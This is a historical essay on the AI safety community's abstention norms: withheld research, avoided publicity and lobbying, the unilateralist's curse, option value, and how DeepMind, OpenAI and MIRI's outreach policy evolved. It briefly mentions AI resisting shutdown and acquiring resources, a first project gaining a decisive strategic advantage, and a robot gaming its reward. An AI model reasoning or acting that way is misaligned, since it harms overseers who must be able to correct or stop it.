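# Abstention norms in the AI safety community and how they fared

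## What the community refused to do, and the reasoning behind refusal

The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and forum writers concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. From about 2010 to 2022, many of its members believed that advanced AI might cause human extinction, but they mostly did not campaign about it or lobby governments. They also left some of their research unpublished, and some of them avoided work that might make AI systems more capable. They held back because they feared making things worse. The community developed several abstention norms, which are shared expectations, written or not, that people should avoid a whole type of action because it might do net harm. Most of these norms later weakened or gave way.

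The network was tiny. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 30 people worked on the technical side of the problem in 2017, and a Vox article put the full-time number at about 50 in 2020. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 forum post that collected both figures, counted by organisation and estimated 277 technical researchers and 86 people in policy, governance and similar work, with a total between 140 and 761. By comparison, Todd put the number of people working on AI capabilities at more than 100,000. The post's author thought that number would be far lower if it included only people who advance the state of the art.

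The oldest organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was founded in 2000 and called itself the Singularity Institute until 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University followed in 2005 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Safety researchers also worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which were building advanced AI. People wrote on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and, from 2018, the Alignment Forum. Many readers were rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong and the study of sound reasoning, or effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and the two movements overlapped. Some discussion of strategy stayed in private documents, partly because the writers worried about what publishing it might lead to.

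The AI safety community was wary of outreach to the general public and usually preferred to persuade experts first. It was also wary of engaging with government, whether by lobbying or by arguing openly for slowing AI down. Some researchers kept their results to themselves, and some people avoided capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable rather than safer.

These norms varied a lot in firmness. MIRI put its rule on unpublished research in writing in 2018. A funder could discourage a type of project by declining to pay for it, without ever stating a rule. Elsewhere, people only knew, or thought they knew, that colleagues would disapprove. A written policy records when and why it was adopted, whereas the evidence for a social expectation is mainly what people recalled afterwards, often after changing their minds.

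80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (2018) is one of the clearer statements of the general caution from that time. It argued that people who start early on a neglected problem have a disproportionate influence on the field's reputation, on who else joins, and on early decisions with lasting effects. A later revision went further, calling AI policy and strategy perhaps "the very riskiest" area that 80,000 Hours recommends, because outsiders dispute the problem's legitimacy, success is hard to measure, and a main goal is to coordinate groups with conflicting interests. It also advised people in doubt to share work privately with a chosen group. The revision mentions the December 2022 fraud charges against the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, so it was written after them and is weaker evidence of what the charity told people in 2018.

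### Information hazards and the two meanings of hype

Much of the theory comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute. The term "information hazard" goes back at least to his 2009 draft of *Information Hazards*. The published paper (Bostrom 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom sorted these risks partly by how the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of a fission bomb, for example, may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer. An idea already in print can still pose an attention hazard, because someone looking for a way to do harm has many possibilities to search through, and public discussion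 of the most potent one shortens the search.

This reasoning supports withholding research, and it also bears on publicity. People in the community used the word "hype" for publicity that inflates expectations of AI. They feared that hype might discredit the field, and also that it might draw money and talent into building AI.

The worry about discredit matches what Bostrom called a signalling hazard. Some topics attract crackpots, and a serious academic who works on one risks looking like a crackpot too. The worry about money and talent is closer to his attention hazard, but only loosely. Bostrom's main example was an adversary choosing a weapon, whereas an AI company may not wish anyone harm. He did acknowledge that information can also be dangerous in ordinary competition, without ill intent.

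People who cite "hype" as a reason for silence may fear that outsiders will not believe talk of very powerful AI, or that they will believe it and want the technology. These fears are in tension, though both could be right about different audiences, since professors might dismiss claims that attract investors. They should say which fear they mean, because the remedies differ. Sober, technical publicity helps with reputation but may attract more investment.

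Bostrom's paper did not recommend silence either. He declined to weigh the hazards of information against its benefits, and said that anyone drawing policy from his catalogue would have to do that first. He warned that clumsy suppression often backfires because secrets attract interest. He also listed a second signalling hazard, this one to society, in which important subjects go unstudied because the ablest researchers avoid them to protect their reputations. A community that kept quiet to look respectable was therefore avoiding one hazard on his list but risking another. The concept of information hazards still spread widely. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards*, an explainer for forum readers, said that many effective altruists and rationalists already knew and used the concept, and tried to clear up misconceptions about it.

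### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several people can each take an action alone, and each wants to do so only if it serves the common good. Each estimates the action's value with some error. The action happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero, and in a large group the highest estimate tends to be too high. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper, named the problem. The journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), treats it more fully. The model comes from auction theory, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize wins it and overpays. The problem arises even though nobody in the model is selfish and the errors are unbiased. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does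 so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose ten people each estimate the value of an action whose true value is −1, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A person acts if their error exceeds +1, which has a 16% chance of happening. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.84^10, or about 18%. So there is an 82% chance that someone takes the harmful action, even though each person alone would probably have made the right decision.

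Now turn the case round. The action is worth +1, and any one of the ten can veto it. Each wrongly judges it harmful with a probability of 16%, and the chance that at least one vetoes it is again 82%. Bostrom and colleagues treated this as the same curse with the sign reversed, and pointed to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. The same arithmetic extends to other ways of deciding:

| Rule among ten people | Action worth −1 goes ahead | Action worth +1 fails to go ahead |
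|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 82% | almost never |
| Anyone may veto | almost never | 82% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Six of ten must agree | 0.2% | 1.3% |

A loose norm of deference, under which people hold back whenever a respected colleague objects, prevents some mistaken actions but causes people to miss some worthwhile ones. A vote would nearly eliminate both errors, but a network with no membership list can't establish who is entitled to vote. Its members can ask around instead, though this may give something like a veto to the most worried person they consult. That might be acceptable where a mistaken action could be catastrophic and a missed one merely disappointing. But with AI risk, blocking a warning that would have averted a catastrophe is as grave as anything a careless campaigner could do.

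The table also assumes that errors are independent, but people who read the same essays tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where all ten share a single error, voting gives no protection, because the harmful action goes ahead 16% of the time and the good one fails 16% of the time under every rule listed. A LessWrong commenter argued similarly that if most people take their opinion from one guru, the guru's view looks like consensus, and dissenters who reached their view separately look like reckless individuals.

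Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which people in such a situation should reduce how often they act alone until the bias is cancelled. They can do this by pooling their reasoning, or by deferring to the group's decision even when they disagree. They can also reason alone, each asking what the action is worth on the assumption that everyone else judged it a bad idea, and setting a higher threshold for acting. For four people, with true values and errors both drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best threshold is an estimated value of 1 instead of 0. By the same arithmetic as before, that cuts the chance that an action worth −1 is taken from about 50% to 9%, while an action worth +1 is still taken 94% of the time. So in the model, a modest amount of extra caution prevents few worthwhile actions. An objector should likewise ask what the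 action is worth on the assumption that everyone else favours it.

In practice, people seem to have remembered the half that urged restraint. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong reply to the paper, complained that members cited the curse especially when they wanted to stop someone else from acting. 80,000 Hours also expected its warnings to weigh most with cautious readers, who least needed them. Because the curse operates through the most optimistic person in the group, advice that reaches only cautious people does not prevent it.

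The historical record gives the principle uneven support, as its own proponents admitted. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with his clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answered that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that the curse benefited them. The LessWrong reply built on the second answer, arguing that heavy pressures towards conformity persist. Its list of admirable unilateralists includes Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who showed that handwashing saved patients. 80,000 Hours cited him as a warning, since quarrels with colleagues got him dismissed as a crank and hospitals dropped the practice for decades. Bostrom and colleagues also conceded that more conformity makes matters worse in a group already biased against acting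 alone. Their model cannot show whether the AI safety community was such a group, which is a factual question.

### Option value and differential progress

The argument from option value, the expected value of keeping a choice available, rests mainly on the fact that people who stay silent can still speak later, but nobody can withdraw a public statement. Schubert and Garfinkel's *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) applied this argument to the effective altruism movement, using the example of white cloth, which is easy to dye black at any time but hard to make white again. They defined the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of going back. Their examples of decisions with low reversibility were growing large and becoming explicitly political, and they saw reason to avoid or delay both while so much was uncertain.

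In its early days, 80,000 Hours took some easy publicity for "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, without being confident that this was the best advice. Years later, many people still thought it was the charity's top recommendation, even though 80,000 Hours had said otherwise several times.

The argument holds only under certain conditions, though. The OECD, describing how cost-benefit analysis should handle irreversible decisions, listed three: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Schubert and Garfinkel likewise noted that the freedom to reverse a strategy is worth nothing if there is no way to learn how valuable the strategy is. Delay also has drawbacks. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, wrote that people often overlooked this: benefits shrink while one waits, opportunities pass, and some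 effects of acting too soon fade by themselves.

To put numbers on one of his examples, suppose that raising an issue with politicians has a 60% chance of being a good idea (+1), a 20% chance of being neutral (0) and a 20% chance of being a bad one (−1). Acting now is worth 0.4 on average. Waiting until the truth is clear, and then acting only if the idea is good, is worth 0.6 minus whatever is lost to the delay. Waiting is therefore better if less than a third of the benefit is lost. But if nobody learns anything by waiting, any loss from the delay makes acting now better. For an abstention norm, it therefore matters a great deal whether anyone was using the time to find out if the idea was good.

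Schubert and Garfinkel also observed that if a movement keeps getting chances to take an irreversible step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some small floor, it will almost certainly take it eventually. At 10% a year, the chance of its happening within ten years is 65%. So when people openly begin doing what they had avoided, that alone is poor evidence that they had learned the old norm was wrong.

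The remaining idea, differential progress, applies most directly to research. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced it as differential technological development. Bostrom argued that people can affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers of others. For AI, this meant that safety should get ahead of capability. It gave people a reason to refuse capabilities research even when the work was interesting and well paid, and to worry about safety research that might also make systems more capable.

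His 2011 paper makes a related argument about military research. A country far ahead in weaponry may gain nothing by inventing the next generation sooner if leaked secrets keep its rivals a fixed distance behind. Both sides then get more destructive weapons sooner, and the gap between them stays the same. Someone who thinks of AI laboratories this way will doubt that a safety-minded group can help by pushing ahead. But the paper also says that a leader may need to keep advancing to hold its lead, and recommends that it then go only as fast as it must to stay ahead. The idea of differential progress can therefore support quite different conclusions, depending on how fast knowledge leaks and who is in front.

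### Judging restraint in hindsight

For each of these norms, we can ask whether the choice was reasonable given what people knew at the time, whether the harm they feared occurred, what was lost by waiting, and what would have happened if they had chosen otherwise.

A reasonable choice can turn out badly. 80,000 Hours drew this distinction when it set aside cases where someone made the best decision available and had bad luck. Judging whether a choice was reasonable therefore requires documents from the time, read with only the knowledge their writers had. Recollections from after 2022 are less useful because everyone knew by then how popular chatbots had become, and it is hard to remember a forecast accurately after learning the outcome.

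The harm from waiting is easy to underestimate because it leaves almost no trace. A campaign that goes wrong produces press coverage and embarrasses its participants, but a researcher who would have joined the field because of a campaign that nobody ran doesn't know they missed it.

The most important question for deciding what to do next time is what would have happened without the restraint, and it rarely has a firm answer. If the community keeps quiet and the feared harm never occurs, the silence may have prevented it, or the danger may never have existed. If someone else causes the harm anyway, the restraint may have been useless, or it may have delayed the harm by several years. MichaelA's point about fading effects adds another difficulty. An issue that campaigners could have raised early may have become prominent later without them, in which case the effect of their silence shrinks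 over time.

Some comparisons are possible where another group did what the community refused to do, or where one laboratory published what another withheld. These comparisons are rough because the groups differ in many ways besides their policies. The groups also affect one another. Once anyone has published, we can no longer observe what would have happened if everyone had kept quiet.

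## Persuading experts before the public, and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Before MIRI began avoiding publicity, when it was still called the Singularity Institute, it ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference about a future in which machines surpass human intelligence. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the fourth summit, in New York in October 2009, and that a weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a popular writer on the subject, and the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder who had given the institute more than $100,000. An event like this could make people excited about AI as easily as it could worry them.

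Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder and the community's central figure, began as an enthusiast. *DoomsdAI*, a New York Times profile reprinted by DT Next, describes how, as a young man, he wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do everything a human brain can. He became convinced that making such a system friendly would be extremely hard, and he spent the following decades warning people about it.

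The preference for persuading experts first seems to have come largely from AI researchers' hostility. In "The Scouts", episode 7 of a podcast about AI, a speaker recalls two camps that hardly talked to each other. Outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom voiced concern, while researchers either gave the risks no thought or feared that the complaints would hurt their funding. Each side thought the other crazy or reckless, and the speaker concluded that researchers had to join the conversation. Press coverage about killer machines would probably have confirmed the researchers' fears, and they were best placed to do the technical work.

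The other motive was the fear of inspiring people to build AI. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten later discussed a claim that everyone in the early 2010s had been trying above all to avoid an AI race. Both this claim and the podcast are recollections, and neither is evidence that anyone laid down a rule against mass publicity. Some prominent people ignored any such preference. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned newspaper readers that the long-term impact of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all.

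### DeepMind's first investor

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis met in 2009 as researchers at University College London, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI. They needed an investor for a project that most AI researchers thought absurd. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which summarises Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, they found one after Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Thiel.

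Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, then went to a party at Thiel's house and talked about why good players value the tension between bishop and knight, which are nominally worth the same. He had spent a year preparing for the meeting because he knew Thiel loved chess. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which cites New York Times reporting. In a 2017 talk, Hassabis recalled that Thiel decided during the first meeting, although Thiel had never invested outside the United States.

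These accounts all date from years later, but they are consistent, and the introduction itself is not in serious doubt. It is harder to say how much it mattered. A founder who prepares for a year to meet one particular investor might well have reached him some other way, but few investors would have considered the idea at all. Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was contrarian, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book. Without Thiel, the company might have started later or smaller, or perhaps not at all.

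Yudkowsky's warnings did not give DeepMind its ambition, though. Legg told TIME in 2023 that more than two decades earlier, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to return to university in 2003 to study AI. His account weakens the claim that safety advocates inspired DeepMind, but it also shows that a popular book about powerful machines helped inspire one of its founders, which is the effect people feared from publicity.

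Legg was also worried about AI early on. Shortly before DeepMind began, he suggested in an online comment that an organisation could back several promising AGI teams while developing safety ideas in the background, then concentrate on safety once one team made serious progress. Other people concerned about risk invested too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later helped to found safety organisations, stayed out of the first funding round, but his fund joined the next two and came to own about 1% of DeepMind.

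From 2012, DeepMind's prospects depended much less on such people. That year Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto produced AlexNet, an image-recognition program that used a neural network trained on graphics processors, and technology companies began competing for people with the same skills. By late 2012 Thiel had given up on further investment, which he thought too expensive and too mainstream. When DeepMind looked for a buyer, Facebook offered more money than Google, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, also wanted the company. Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million, over 200 times Thiel's original investment.

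Musk contributed to that sale. He owned a small share of DeepMind and bragged about it to Larry Page, the Google co-founder. According to Millicosm, that is how Google noticed DeepMind. Google had plenty of reasons to buy AI companies in 2014, so it might well have found DeepMind anyway.

### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

In *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than any human could determine the future, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. He also argued that the first project to build such a machine might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.

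That second argument can lead someone who trusts nobody with such a machine to want everyone to stop, but it can also lead someone with money who distrusts one company in particular to try to build the machine first. Bostrom warned that a race could lead developers to neglect safety, and he urged them to collaborate and to build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. A reader could agree with all of that and still conclude that the best way to achieve those aims was to found a laboratory committed to them.

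AI researchers were mostly unimpressed by Bostrom's book and often dismissed it as philosophy. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he spoke of "summoning the demon". His alarm predated the book, since he had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity, months before the book appeared. The book may have strengthened his fears and given him an Oxford philosopher to cite. There is stronger evidence that it influenced Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman read the book, and in February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

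The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded in 2014, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers wanted to bring leading AI builders together with experts in economics, law and ethics and to identify useful research. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), they admitted no media and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which nobody shares a speaker's statements without permission, "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions". They kept the meeting private until it was over, though most of the speakers later posted their talks.

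This is better evidence of a quiet approach than any of the recollections, because the organisers wrote down what they were doing and why. They gave candour as their reason and did not mention the risk of inspiring competitors. The guest list makes it hard to believe that this risk was their main concern, since Musk and all three founders of DeepMind came. The AI researchers included Thomas Dietterich and Margaret Boden. Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, also lists Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who worked on decision theory and existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) recorded that it helped organise the event and write the technical agenda.

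An open letter accompanied the meeting. Its signatories called for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and attached a list of research priorities. Unlike those who signed the best-known open letter of 2023, they did not ask anyone to slow down, so the letter was easy for people building AI to sign, and DeepMind's founders did. That same month, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. By July the institute had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, or roughly $190,000 each. This was a lot of money for a field that still had only a few dozen full-time researchers two years later.

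Worrying about AI risk then became somewhat more respectable. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which framed the worry as questions that machine-learning researchers could test in experiments, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from gaming its reward. A leading machine-learning conference hosted a workshop on safety, and Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning experts that year and found that the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called it a sequel to the "landmark" Puerto Rico conference in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

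The quiet approach built a small research field and made the subject safe to discuss, but it did not convince most of the profession that the problem was urgent. Most academics regarded alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, as "very fringe" until quite recently, the Montreal professor David Krueger said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. One safety researcher has recalled that when he told colleagues at conferences around 2016 that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would call it cool and then describe their own work. Legg told TIME that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent figures in deep learning, thought his forecast of human-level AI by 2028 was crazy until 2023. By then, chatbots were persuading researchers who had remained unconvinced after eight years of conferences and papers.

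### The emails before OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it might attract many of the top 50 or so people, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world and staff receiving start-up-like pay. Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that collects emails from public records, reproduces the message in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

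Altman's message is the best single piece of evidence about why OpenAI exists, because he wrote it before the organisation had a name or a reputation, or faced a lawsuit. His fear of AI became a reason to build it largely because he assumed that nobody could stop it. He gave no argument for that assumption in the message, and the safety community, which avoided arguing for slowdowns, gave him little reason to doubt it.

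Distrust of Google also recurs in the later correspondence. Musk feared what would happen if DeepMind won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that Musk was worried Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes both, along with Altman passing on news that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". Brockman hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company, but DeepMind evidently saw OpenAI as a competitor.

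According to Mallaby, Hassabis had hoped to gather the best AI developers into a single team, which could take care over safety because it had no rivals. As part of the sale to Google, he had bargained for an oversight committee, and he invited Musk, who was well connected and worried about AI, to join it in an attempt to keep him involved. Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of the committee at SpaceX and heard DeepMind's plans, which showed Musk how far ahead the company was. Both men then backed OpenAI. *Book review* quotes Mallaby's account that Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him.

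In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026) and traced OpenAI's origin to a conversation with Page. By Musk's account, he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying that he then looked for the opposite of Google and arrived at "an open-source nonprofit".

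Musk gave this account under oath, but he had an obvious interest in it, since his case rested on OpenAI having had a charitable purpose from the start. Some other evidence fits poorly with his account. In an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI published in its own defence, Musk wrote that the planned structure did not seem optimal and that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. He also acknowledged in court that his later AI company, xAI, is for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Altman testified in May that it was Musk who had wanted control of the organisation (Hairsine, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, 2026).

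The two sides disagreed about who had betrayed whom, but much less about how OpenAI began. According to evidence submitted before the trial and described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly and safely than Google and Facebook, which matches the email of May 2015. The trial therefore strengthened the case that fear of AI in the wrong hands was a real motive for founding OpenAI, though it could not establish where Musk and Altman's fear came from. A quarrel with Page explains why Musk distrusted Google, but Musk must already have been worried about extinction to start it.

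### Whether the warnings sped up the race

People were blaming AI risk advocacy for the AI race well before ChatGPT. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Alexander Berger of the funder Open Philanthropy relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say Nielsen was right, but he thought the community had not grappled with the possibility. Yudkowsky regarded the launch of OpenAI as a catastrophe. According to Big Think, he later told the journalist Ezra Klein that this was the day he realised humanity probably wasn't going to survive.

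Altman made the best-known version of the claim in a tweet of 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces. He wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and being "critical in the decision to start openai".

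Some parts of this tweet are more reliable than others. Altman was there when OpenAI began, so his account of that decision is first-hand, though he gave it seven years later. What he wrote about DeepMind was second-hand, but other accounts support it. His comparison of Yudkowsky with everyone else is an opinion, and it is hard to defend given what Hinton's laboratory did in 2012. Altman also had a motive to provoke Yudkowsky, who had publicly suggested two months earlier that people like Altman were leading humanity to its doom. Saying that Yudkowsky had caused what he feared was an effective reply.

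The main objection to the claim is that deep learning was advancing anyway. AlexNet came from a university laboratory that owed nothing to the safety community, and by 2014 several rich buyers wanted DeepMind. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. The technology and the commercial interest in it would have existed without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the Singularity Summit.

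The ingredients for a race don't determine when it begins, however. Google and DeepMind both had language models before ChatGPT, but as Millicosm notes, neither had made them central to its strategy. Mallaby concludes that AI companies lost their incentives to move gradually once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, and five months after its release Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer of his book was not convinced, and pointed out that by the book's own evidence, Altman and Musk set off a race for reasons that had nothing to do with China, the usual excuse.

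The disagreement is over how likely it is that OpenAI would never have existed without the warnings, and how much later a product like ChatGPT would have arrived without OpenAI. If the chance was even and the delay was two years, the warnings brought the race forward by a year on average. If the chance was even but Google or a start-up would have released such a product within six months, the average is at most three months. The chance and the delay are both guesses, and nobody has a good way to measure either. The warnings probably sped things up somewhat, mostly through OpenAI, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause of the progress that followed.

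Some of the acceleration also brought benefits. Legg cared about safety, so DeepMind had a technical safety team, which he led. OpenAI hired several of the best-known alignment researchers, some of whom later left to found Anthropic. Laboratories whose founders had never heard the arguments might have invested less in such work. But the founders' good intentions were a weak safeguard. DeepMind's oversight committee no longer exists, and people who believe their own laboratory is the responsible one have a strong motive to race.

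The important steps were a private introduction to an investor, a boast to a fellow billionaire, a committee meeting at SpaceX and an email between two men who knew each other. Ordinary publicity had little to do with them. Even *Superintelligence*, which anyone could buy, mattered here mainly because a few rich people read it. All of this was outreach to elites, which the preference for persuading experts before the public encouraged.

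Reaching a mass audience also carried risks. Kurzweil had inspired Legg, and Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online serial that he began in 2010 to spread rationalist ideas, reached many young readers. The New York Times reporter who profiled him routinely met employees of leading AI companies who said, somewhat sheepishly, that it had inspired their choice of career. The fear that talk of powerful AI would attract builders was therefore well founded. But an ordinary reader who became frightened could not start a laboratory, whereas Musk and Altman could do so within the year. Anyone worried about attracting builders had most reason to be careful around wealthy founders, whom the community was especially keen to persuade. A large public campaign might have drawn in more builders, or it might have produced voters who wanted the laboratories regulated. Nobody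 ran one in those years, so the two approaches can't be compared.

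## MIRI's withdrawal from public outreach and its return

MIRI changed its policy on public outreach twice and explained each change in writing. It later said that from about 2006 to 2012 it had mainly tried to build communities of people who worried about existential risk or wanted to reason better. Its August 2011 plan ranked outreach, education and fundraising second, behind research. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credited most of the outreach and education to the Singularity Summit and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills and began inside MIRI.

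In 2012 Singularity University, a Californian organisation that runs courses on emerging technology, offered to take over the Summit. MIRI provisionally decided that summer to cut back its outreach if the deal went through, and the sale closed in December. The offer was part of the reason MIRI withdrew, since according to its *2013 in Review* it would otherwise have kept running the conference.

### The reasons MIRI gave in 2013

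In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would put "less effort into public outreach" and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, its name for a self-improving AI with humane values. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much. The Future of Humanity Institute and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had university prestige that MIRI could not match, were also taking up the work. Mathematics seemed a better way to reach experts. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft result, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on it.

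MIRI continued some outreach and reviewed the results. In 2013 its staff spoke to general audiences at Stanford, Oxford, three technology companies and a conference for effective altruists. One staff member's rough attendance figures add up to about 195 people, compared with more than 800 at the 2009 Summit. MIRI could trace donations only to the effective altruists. It blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar ideas a listener has to absorb before the conclusion makes sense.

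Indirect outreach seemed to work better. MIRI kept Yudkowsky on salary while he wrote new chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and it gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters. When someone first donated or did useful research, a staff member usually asked how they had found MIRI, and the serial was the most common answer. But MIRI asked only people who had gone on to help, so it missed readers who went on to make AI more capable. The New York Times reporter's encounters with employees of AI companies suggest there were eventually quite a few such readers.

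MIRI did not mention hype, or any danger that publicity might inspire people to build AI, in its April 2013 strategy or its review of that year's outreach. Its behaviour also fits poorly with such a fear. It invited journalists to two events and counted the lack of major press stories as a failure. It expected to publish something about *Transcendence*, a forthcoming film about superintelligent AI, because the film could bring "many eyeballs" to its writings. The closest it came to worrying about hype was a complaint that Yudkowsky's early appeals had attracted people interested in future technology rather than people who could reason well.

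MIRI may also have had reasons it kept private, since donors who had paid for the Summit might not have wanted to hear that it was dangerous. But in 2018 MIRI openly gave the fear of advancing AI as one reason for keeping its research unpublished, so it was evidently willing to state such reasons. Years later, a MIRI employee answering critics of its fundraising said that this fear did explain the research policy, but that people overstated it, and that it wasn't why MIRI published so little about its output and budget. The later story that everyone was trying above all to avoid a race therefore does not reliably explain why MIRI gave up the Summit.

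### "We really genuinely don't mean outreach"

Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, wrote more bluntly in November 2018 that when MIRI said it was doing alignment research, "we really genuinely don't mean outreach" (Soares 2018). MIRI was not trying to persuade machine-learning researchers to take the risk more seriously, or to build up the field in any other way.

Soares wrote that well-targeted outreach could be highly valuable, but that influencing people and building the field already made up a large majority of the activity motivated by concern about advanced AI. He thought MIRI's comparative advantage was in research. He also linked the change to the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, before which outreach had felt more like MIRI's job.

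Soares also argued that the ideas weren't ready. MIRI called its research "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He believed that scientists could tell when an advocate's concepts were incoherent, and that concern about AI had spread among machine-learning researchers only once its main proponents had become less confused. He pointed to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a book that let a 14-year-old skip the muddled debates of the 1990s. On this view, a small group that sorted out the remaining concepts would do more for persuasion than a group that started outreach straight away.

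Soares's notion of outreach included people picking technical problems partly to draw others into the field. By that definition, a great deal of outreach was indeed going on, but very little of it was aimed at the general public. His argument gave MIRI a good reason to leave workshops and conferences to others and a much weaker one for not addressing the public.

The argument from unfinished concepts also meant that MIRI might wait indefinitely. In December 2020, MIRI conceded that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. The concepts were still unfinished in 2023, when the public and some very prominent scientists began to pay attention, persuaded more by chatbots than by any progress in deconfusion.

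### The reversal

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023 and explained why in an update in January 2024. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, set out three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, communication with a broad audience, and research. He expected the first two to take priority over the third.

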